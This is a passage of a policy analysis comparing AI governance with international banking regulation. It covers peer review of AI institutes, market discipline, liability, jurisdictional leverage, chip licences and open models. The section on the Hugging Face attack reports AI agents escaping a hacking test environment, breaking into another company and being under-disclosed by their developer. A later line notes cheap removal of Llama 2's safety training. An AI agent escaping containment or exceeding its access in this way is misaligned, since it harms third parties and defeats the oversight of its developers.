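AI institutes could start by reviewing one another's work, which they can already judge against the guidance on automated tests that Network members completed in July 2026. They could hardly start by grading one another on how well they control developers, since most institutes have no power to compel developers.

If the Japanese institute volunteered, it would first assess itself against the guidance and agree with the reviewers on two or three of its published evaluations to examine. A team from, say, Canada, France and South Korea would then check whether the institute had looked for contamination, recorded changes in method and stated its uncertainty. The team could also rerun one test on an open model, which would not require a company's permission.

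If the institute had departed from the guidance, the team could repeat the test with the recommended method and report how much the score changed. Basel similarly estimates how much a deviation changes a capital ratio. The change in score could be large, since different prompts moved one model's score by more than nine points in the Network's first joint exercise.

Reviewers could also examine what the institute can do. Useful figures would include the number of evaluators it employs, how many of the year's leading models it tested before release, how many days it had for each, and whether it got a version without safeguards. In a July 2026 commentary, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a similar proposal to map countries' capacity continuously, with less emphasis on ranking them. Less emphasis on ranking seems right for figures on access, because a low number may be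 the developers' fault. Reviewers should publish those figures without turning them into a grade.

Grades for particular practices would make sense from the start, but an overall grade probably would not, because the guidance is only advice, it allows different ways of prompting a model, and some institutes have barely opened. Independent reviewers would also be scarce. Many institutes have learned from the British institute and use its software, so British reviewers might end up grading others on how closely they follow British practices.

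The review should also cover how well the institute protects confidential information. A good result would give companies and other governments a reason to share more with the institute.

### Secrecy

Bank reviews also have to handle confidential data. In the 2014 review, the EU's banking authority gave the assessors only summary statistics to keep the banks anonymous. The Basel Committee acknowledged that the assessors had to accept the quality of the data in good faith and mostly could not tell how the effects of a deviation differed between member states. They could still do most of their work because the rules they were comparing were public.

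AI institutes may hold more dangerous information, such as a method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack. Thurnherr proposes two questions about anything that the British or American institute might usefully share with the Network. Could it include a company's proprietary information? Could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked? She then sorts information into three groups:

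- Share by default: standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents, and lessons about running an institute.
- Decide case by case: preliminary research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, and results from before a model's release if the institute shares them afterwards.
- Withhold from the Network, though perhaps share with a trusted ally: results before a model is released, access to the unreleased model, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, and model weights.

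Most of the information reviewers would need for a first exercise is in the default or case-by-case groups. The main difficulty is sharing detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, but reviewers could avoid needing these by choosing a harmless test. Concerns about secrecy are therefore a poor reason not to start peer review.

The Network may be unable to warn its members about a particular model in time. Thurnherr proposes withholding results until the model's release, partly because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets. But a warning is most useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or delay.

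Governments can restrict access as well. The United States blocked the British institute's early access for 17 days. According to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House had asked developers to wait until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Thurnherr had treated the British and American institutes as the members best placed to inform the rest, but warned that they might lose that advantage.

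Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, shortly after the British institute regained access. They agreed to work on compatible security standards and to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They also agreed to improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is a long-standing intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. However, the Cabinet Office announcement does not specify what each side must share or by when, and the two governments are only exploring coordinated evaluations.

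This is close to the sharing between trusted allies that Thurnherr had in mind. Australia, Britain and Canada now each have an AI agreement with the other two. If sensitive findings are shared mainly through Five Eyes, four of the Network's ten members could receive them, while the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would depend on separate arrangements. Those six could review the British institute's published methods but not the most important tests.

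Bank supervisors have partly solved the same problem. The authorities that oversee a large international bank meet in a supervisory college, where they exchange confidential information under written agreements. AI institutes could form a similar small group for an unreleased model. The group would examine the secret test and tell the rest of the Network whether the method met the agreed guidance, without revealing the details. The other institutes would have to trust that verdict, much as the Basel assessors had to trust the EU's summary statistics.

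## Penalties from investors, customers and insurers

European legislators kept the discount for small-business loans even after the Basel Committee's reviewers gave the EU a poor grade in 2014. They might have reconsidered if investors had charged European banks more to borrow. Brummer's account of why states follow financial soft law relies heavily on this kind of market discipline.

Market discipline works only if someone outside the firm meets four conditions:

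- They can observe that the firm has broken a standard or is taking more risk.
- They would bear some of the cost if things went wrong.
- They can withdraw money or custom, or charge more.
- They don't expect a government to rescue them.

### How investors penalise a bank

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, so its depositors could see that it was in trouble. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed the day after. The US government then guaranteed all the deposits, which gives large depositors at other banks less reason to be careful.

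Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirement until it failed. Its capital ratio left out most of the losses on bonds it still held, and those losses frightened depositors. Investors punish a bank they think may fail, even if it meets Basel standards.

In calmer times, the penalty is a higher interest rate. A bank with 100 billion euros of market funding pays an extra 500 million euros a year if its creditors ask for half a percentage point more. Credit ratings help creditors who cannot study the bank themselves. Counterparties can also demand collateral. When rating agencies downgraded the American insurer AIG on 15 September 2008, its counterparties could demand so much collateral that AIG needed a Federal Reserve loan of up to $85 billion the next day.

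The rating agencies had been less alert in other cases, and still rated Lehman Brothers investment grade in the week it went bankrupt. Creditors who expect a bank to be rescued also have less reason to examine its risks. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated that such expectations gave large banks a subsidy of up to $70 billion in the United States and $300 billion in the euro area in 2011–12.

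### Borrowing costs and the grey list

Much of the statistical evidence on whether investors reward compliance with standards concerns countries, not banks. In 1996 and 1997 the IMF introduced voluntary standards for how governments publish economic data. *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms* (Choi and Hashimoto, 2017) compares the spreads on emerging-market government bonds before and after governments signed up. A spread is the extra interest a government pays over what a safe borrower such as the US Treasury pays. Spreads fell by about 15 percent within a year, or roughly 0.75 percentage points from an average of 5.5. A government that issued $1 billion of bonds at the lower spread would save about $7.5 million a year.

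Governments might sign up when their prospects are improving anyway. Choi and Hashimoto found no unusual movement in growth, inflation or debt before governments signed up, though their sample was small. Glennerster and Shin (2008), in *Does Transparency Pay?*, addressed the same problem using the IMF's existing timetable for country reports, which affected when each government got the option to publish more. They also found that transparency lowered borrowing costs. However, Choi and Hashimoto acknowledge that another team repeated some of the early studies with newer data and found no significant benefit.

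Choi and Hashimoto found a smaller fall in spreads when they measured from the date a country met the requirements rather than the date it signed up. Investors may have expected compliance and priced it in early. Even so, governments seem to have received much of the benefit before they complied.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets non-binding standards against money laundering, publicly names countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix these weaknesses and face no formal restrictions on transactions. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that such a list can still harm countries that do not comply, because banks and investors may restrict those countries' access to capital if the assessor is credible and countries compete for capital.

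In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country. Their data covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so for a country that produces $100 billion a year, the fall would be $1.9 billion in a quarter.

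A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the official listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the FATF's evaluation, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates. After the FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

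Even the lower estimate implies a serious penalty, but it is uncertain. Some of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui note that results on blacklisting vary with the sample and the definition of a listing. Banks can also buy risk profiles of individual clients, which are more informative than a country's place on a list.

Lagarda and Verastegui attribute much of the fall to banks' compliance procedures. A bank that handles dirty money can face large fines from its own supervisor, so it may do less business in a grey-listed country. To that extent, the penalty for breaking a soft-law standard depends on binding law elsewhere.

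Investors are less likely to punish a country that adopts a standard but enforces it weakly, as several East Asian governments did after 1997. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, concluded that market pressure on them to comply was often weak. Investors had little information about compliance because the IMF's assessments were voluntary, and by February 2004 China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published none. Published data did not always help. Thailand had posted data under the IMF's standard for more than nine months when its currency collapsed in July 1997.

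### Customers and strangers

For some failures, customers of frontier developers meet most of the four conditions. A law firm notices when a model invents court cases, is harmed by it, and can switch to another supplier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that market forces already give companies a reason to prevent such "product accidents". Market forces do much less to prevent accidents that hurt people who never dealt with the company. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack a hospital, the patients can't take their business away from the developer because they aren't its customers, and the developer's customers may not be harmed at all.

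The main obstacle to market discipline in AI is that most of the people at risk from a dangerous model have no contract with its developer. Bank failures also harm bystanders, but a bank's uninsured depositors and bondholders stand to lose their own money. AI customers also can't observe much of the relevant conduct, such as how a company tests its unreleased models.

It is harder to judge whether investors expect a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government could backstop the financing of the company's chips, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. Investors may doubt him, because governments have rescued banks after similar assurances.

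### Insurers

An insurer could give AI developers a reason to care about harm to third parties, because it pays the damages if those people win in court. It can inspect a company, charge it more for careless conduct or refuse to cover it. But insurance also covers some of the company's losses, so the company can become less careful if the insurer does none of these things.

So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their own exposure to AI claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI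 from corporate liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but often with low limits. A company with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally claims that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in the problem, as the founder of a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, and her claim fits liability insurance better than cyber insurance.

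The new liability exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which might then demand safer models from developers. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to customers of the most and least careful developers, so it does not reward developers for being safe. To discipline developers, insurers would have to offer better terms for safer conduct.

Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* proposes questions that insurers could ask, such as whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops it from reaching other systems. A company with poor answers might pay higher premiums or lose some of its cover. If insurers put such questions to frontier developers and based premiums on the answers, they would act much more like a bank's creditors.

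Existing insurance policies would offer little help in a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to aicentral. Insurers fear one faulty model that causes thousands of claims at the same time.

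### Buyers, investors and gatekeepers

Large companies already ask AI suppliers for some evidence of good conduct. Trout writes that developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to these companies. But these buyers mainly want to protect their own data and operations.

Governments could protect the wider public by buying only models that an independent evaluator has tested for severe risks. The US government attaches conditions to its AI purchases, but for other purposes. An executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A powerful customer can also punish a developer for setting stricter limits than the customer wants. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous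 weapons.

Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta must describe material risks in public filings. OpenAI was still private in the summer of 2026, so it did not have to file such reports or publish audited accounts, although large investors can negotiate for information. Investors can lose no more than their stake, while a leading model could make them very rich, so many will accept risks that people with no stake in the company would not.

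Cloud providers and app stores can act quickly. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, after users posted calls for violence around the attack on the US Capitol. They would probably hesitate to treat a leading AI developer this way, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Removing an app also would not stop a dangerous internal test.

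Outside audits could show investors, customers and insurers what they cannot see for themselves. But under the voluntary White House Accord, the promised auditors report to the company's own board, so investors and customers will learn the results only if the company publishes them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to a complaint California later filed against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or its commercial services. The incident harmed another company and its customers, who had no OpenAI contract to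 cancel in response.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August. The public learned of this incident early because the victim was a technology company that noticed the break-in and disclosed it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 of those cases. If so, customers and insurers who relied on its disclosures knew of at most a third of these cases.

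The commercial figures that journalists reported afterwards show no obvious penalty, but they are unaudited. On 13 August The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A rise of 75 percent in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Also on 29 September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Investors had not yet agreed to the higher valuation.

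This growth does not rule out a penalty, because OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack. The company began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and new sales may have hidden lost ones. Some large customers may have contracts that keep them from leaving until renewal. Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI also had no alternative supplier with an obviously better record, since Anthropic and Google had disclosed similar incidents, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Comparing new contracts at OpenAI and its rivals after each disclosure would be a better test, but the companies do not publish that information.

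OpenAI did bear other costs. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that the company responded to a lawsuit by pointing out that it had slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. A delayed release can be expensive. But OpenAI's managers made that decision themselves, and outsiders can't tell how much they were worried about customers, courts, regulators or the danger itself.

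In August, the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies in response, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Most such policies assume a specific security event, such as a break-in, but an AI agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. The reviews concerned policies in general, and the effect on OpenAI's own premiums is not public.

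AI developers therefore face some market discipline. It gives them some reason to avoid harming their customers, but the Hugging Face case offers little evidence that it gives them reason to avoid harming third parties.

### Could liability or disclosure fill the gap?

Supporters of liability can reply that courts can make developers pay for harm to strangers. If a developer had to compensate everyone its models hurt, its investors and insurers would have a reason to examine its safety practices.

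The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach are an early test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and turned off safety classifiers for a test without carefully supervising the agents. LASST claims a right to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law because it spent staff time and resources on the incident, according to Business Today. Hugging Face, the company attacked, worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and is not a party to the suit.

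Florida and California have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. An injunction like the one Florida seeks could hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few customers.

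It is unclear how well old laws fit such cases. California's anti-hacking statute applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, so a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts when no employee ordered the break-in. In other cases, victims may never find out which company's model harmed them.

What a company can pay also limits damages. Trout takes about $20 billion as the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company. He thinks companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much, but some start-ups could not. His revenue figures for the start-ups date from 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown enormously since. Even so, a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion, and once damages have bankrupted a company, any further damages cost its owners nothing.

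Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only. A specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to care how safely they work. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover itself, because no one else would have money at stake.

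Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research. Sceptics can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, which addresses underpricing better than it addresses superficial compliance. It would also have to set its first premiums largely by judgement, because there is almost no record of catastrophic AI losses.

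Governments could instead require developers to disclose incidents, but this would help outsiders observe unsafe conduct only if the reports are public and name the company. California keeps the incident reports it receives under SB 53 confidential and is due to publish only anonymised summaries, from which investors will learn little about a particular developer. Even a customer who reads a full report has no financial reason to act on harm to somebody else. Disclosure would probably have more effect if developers were also liable, because victims could use the reports in court and insurers could use them to set premiums.

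Liability could also give soft law some force. American courts can treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A developer that ignored its Seoul promises might therefore find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even though nobody can enforce those promises directly. Victims in other countries would benefit only if they could sue in a court with power over the developer, often one in its home jurisdiction.

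## The leverage of home jurisdictions

Courts in a developer's home jurisdiction can order the developer to pay damages or stop a project, and legislators there can rewrite the rules it works under. A host jurisdiction, meaning a state in which a foreign company does business, can attach conditions to that business or forbid it, but it has little control over what the company does at home.

Regulators in a large financial centre have both home and host powers. The Federal Reserve supervises JPMorgan Chase as its home authority and decides, as a host authority, what Deutsche Bank must do to operate in New York. Since 2016, foreign banks with large American operations have had to put most of those operations under a US holding company with its own capital. According to the GlobalCapital opinion piece *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, this requirement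 flouts a compromise between home and host regulators that the FSB had drafted.

Many accounts credit New York and London with much of the spread of Basel standards. Whether AI has a similar source of influence depends on which of the two powers drove that spread.

### The agreement of 1987

On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks, the Bank of England and the US federal banking agencies proposed a common way to measure bank capital. Their main stated aim, in *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (Bank of England and Federal Reserve, 1987), was to make supervision more similar across countries with major banking centres. The plan sorted loans and other commitments, such as guarantees, into five risk weights from 0 to 100 percent. Regulators would publish one minimum ratio for all banks in both countries and set a confidential, usually much higher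 one for each bank.

In its 1987 notice *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, the Bank of England expressed hope that Japan and the rest of the Group of Ten would follow the two countries, but made no threat. However, a minimum capital standard for "all banks in both countries" would presumably cover foreign-owned banks there. According to some accounts reported in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001), Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in the UK and US. The Group of Ten's central bankers agreed on common guidelines in December 1987.

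Oatley and Nabors (1998) describe the episode more harshly in *Redistributive Cooperation*. They argue that American policymakers wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that agreement came only after the United States used its market power to rule out the status quo.

Most of the world's ten largest banks at the time were Japanese. If American regulators had made Citibank hold more capital but Japanese banks had not faced the same requirement, Japanese banks could have taken some of Citibank's business. The United States and Britain had leverage over Japan mainly as host jurisdictions, because Japanese banks wanted to operate in New York and London.

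### When other countries follow

Simmons asks what happens after a dominant financial centre adopts a new rule. She assumes that the United States, as the dominant centre, chooses its rules for domestic reasons and has a large enough market to keep them even if other countries refuse to copy them. The result then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether the United States suffers if they don't.

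| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by not copying |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant centre suffers if they don't copy | Bank capital: market pressure spreads the rule, and international bodies give technical help | Money laundering: the rule spreads only under political pressure, through a body that monitors and penalises |
| Dominant centre suffers little | Company accounts: firms adopt the rule to reach American investors | Sharing information on securities fraud: regulators make deals with one another in pairs |

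Countries copied the capital standard because banks from countries with weak rules look like risky partners. By 1994, all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements had capital requirements, and 92 percent reported using a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes a similar concern for reputation among regulators and large banks in poorer countries.

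Market access also changed how companies kept their accounts. Daimler-Benz made a profit of 615 million Deutsche marks in 1993 under German rules. To list its shares in New York, it had to recalculate under American rules, and the profit became a loss of 1.8 billion.

Money laundering was harder to address, because a country that keeps bank secrecy attracts more business when others give it up. The US Congress gave the president power to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing system, which settles dollar payments. This power had little effect, partly because officials feared that foreigners would build an alternative or retaliate against American banks. The United States then worked through the Financial Action Task Force, which now keeps the grey list and has its members review one another.

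Simmons concedes that information-sharing fits her framework least well. She expected little cooperation on it, but by the end of 1997 US regulators had more than ninety agreements with foreign counterparts. This is mildly encouraging for AI institutes, since many of their agreements are also bilateral.

AI duties would fall in different parts of the table. Publishing a safety framework resembles publishing accounts, since a company can submit the framework it wrote for California to the EU at little extra cost. A duty to hold back a dangerous model is closer to the rules on money laundering. The more states forbid the model, the more customers are left for a developer in a state that allows it, and the damage can cross borders. On Simmons's account, such a duty needs a body with real powers to monitor and punish.

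Her account also starts with a dominant state that has adopted a rule. The United States has so far relied mainly on state laws and a voluntary accord for the safety of frontier models, so other countries have no national American standard to copy.

### How concentrated AI is

In November 2025, the FSB's list of the most important banks had 29 banks from ten countries. Eight were American, five Chinese, four French, three British, three Japanese and two Canadian. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland had one each. The four largest banks by assets were all Chinese.

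AI developers are much less spread out. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of AI supercomputers with the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025, about 75 percent of the combined performance in the dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity. Both sets of figures are well over a year old, so they are only a rough guide to the end of 2026.

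| Share | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks on the FSB list, 2025 | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| Notable AI models, 2024 (United States, China and Europe only) | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated, but no country controls every stage. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs for the finest circuits. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have some leverage over AI, even though neither is home to a leading developer.

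### Fewer states, each with a veto

A rule that only the United States and China adopted would cover most frontier developers, and negotiators in a small group can watch one another more closely. Agreement on AI might therefore be easier than agreement on banking.

But concentration also makes a refusal more damaging. If the United States left the Basel system, 21 of the 29 banks on the FSB's list would still be based in member jurisdictions, whereas an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Even in banking, the EU and Britain postponed their market-risk rules when the United States was late, so a state with little more than a quarter of the biggest banks can delay the others.

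A state with most of the industry also has more reason to protect it. It gets much of the tax revenue and military advantage, while people everywhere bear the risk of an accident. The United States still made the 1987 agreement because its regulators already wanted tougher capital rules at home, and a common standard protected American banks from rivals under looser rules. American AI developers have few binding federal safety duties, so they would gain much less if foreign rivals had to meet the same duties.

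This could change if Congress passed a costly safety law. Developers would then have a reason to ask the US government for an international standard, as internationally active banks did in the 1980s. People who want such a standard may therefore do better to push for an American law first, though developers might cite foreign competition to oppose it.

For now, the US government opposes global rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump restated the position at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also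 said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management and, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, called for cooperation.

The Trump administration does intervene at home. It signed the September accord with developers, and it reportedly put its own agencies' reviews of new models ahead of the British institute's. It has also tried to keep other American authorities from setting rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration seems to object less to government control over AI than to sharing that control. If so, it might accept an international standard based on American practice, but probably not one that lets foreigners judge American companies.

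A future president who wanted such a standard would still need support at home. *US Foreign Policy and the Governance of Finance* points out that the United States cannot cooperate abroad on finance unless its own policymakers cooperate, and that interest groups and agencies can change the terms. The dispute over the output floor is an example. An AI agreement would have to get through the same process, with fewer but richer companies lobbying against it.

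### What a host can do

The EU is home to few frontier developers but is a large market for all of them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, in steps:

1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
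3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk.
4. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the limit would be $1.2 billion. Because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, its information requests have more force than any AI institute's request for voluntary access. However, developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

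Italy has shown that a host country can get a foreign AI company to change its product. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. These changes were a small burden compared with losing Italy. A company may prefer to stay away if the demands are heavier or less predictable. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment.

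The EU would also hurt itself by excluding a leading model. A German manufacturer that could no longer borrow from JPMorgan could get much the same loan from BNP Paribas. If it lost access to the best American models, it would have to use weaker ones while its foreign competitors kept the best. Mistral AI offers a European alternative, but its models are not yet as good. The threat of a ban is therefore less credible than the threat of a fine, though the Commission might still ban a model that had already caused serious harm.

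European officials also have to consider retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies.

The Commission has the least leverage over models that a developer never offers in Europe. A company could use its most capable model only for internal research, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from this kind of work.

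Only part of the mechanism that spread the Basel standards exists for AI. One large host jurisdiction enforces safety rules on foreign developers, but it depends on the companies it regulates, and the dominant home jurisdiction does not back an international standard.

### Chip licences

The United States can also deny foreigners the chips it supplies, which gives it stronger leverage than control over access to a market. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the United States already required licences to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. But Chinese companies could still rent such chips in foreign data centres.

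The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The licensing threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A developer running 750 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

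The rule applies well beyond the United States. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a data centre that already has the chips may need American permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer. Advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department warned that it might restrict imports from states that tolerate evasion, or tighten their access to chips, whereas regulators in 1987 left a threat of this kind unspoken.

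So far the United States has used this leverage for national security rather than to spread safety standards. Licensing depends mainly on who the customers are and where they are based, not on how they test their models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the bodies exercising this power are more political than the Basel Committee.

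The US government could attach safety conditions to its chip export licences. A Biden-era rule, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, would have given data-centre operators easier access to chips if they met security requirements. Singapore, a member of the Network, would have a strong reason to accept such conditions. But an American developer needs no export licence to train a model in Texas, so the conditions would bind foreign companies but not most frontier developers.

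Heavy use could also weaken this leverage. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the companies were probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying that American policy works. American officials had a similar worry about the dollar clearing system in the 1980s.

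### Models that anyone can download

Home and host states can both exert control through a developer that keeps its model's weights private. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run their own copy. The home state can forbid publication or set conditions on it beforehand, but it can't recall the copies afterwards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights or use R1 through other companies. Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the official line on politics, but this did not stop the American company Perplexity from publishing a version of R1 in February that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

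Users can undo safety training as well. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission could fine the developer of an open model that poses such risk and order it to withdraw the model, but neither step would delete copies on private computers.

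Financial regulators have faced a small version of this problem. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Its core code kept running because nobody could switch it off. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, since software that no one can own or change is not property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. While the sanctions were in force, many law-abiding users stayed away. A state could similarly discourage banks and hospitals from using a dangerous open model, but this would deter criminals much less.

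Chip controls help a little, because running the largest open models for many users requires expensive hardware. The November rule does not apply to published weights. Holland & Knight note that it also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, though that control had never covered open ones.

Open models also benefit host states. An institute can test one without the developer's permission, as the Network's members did in their first joint exercises. European companies that can run a good open model depend less on American suppliers, which makes it easier for the Commission to threaten those suppliers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a different measure, it estimated the gap at about three months.

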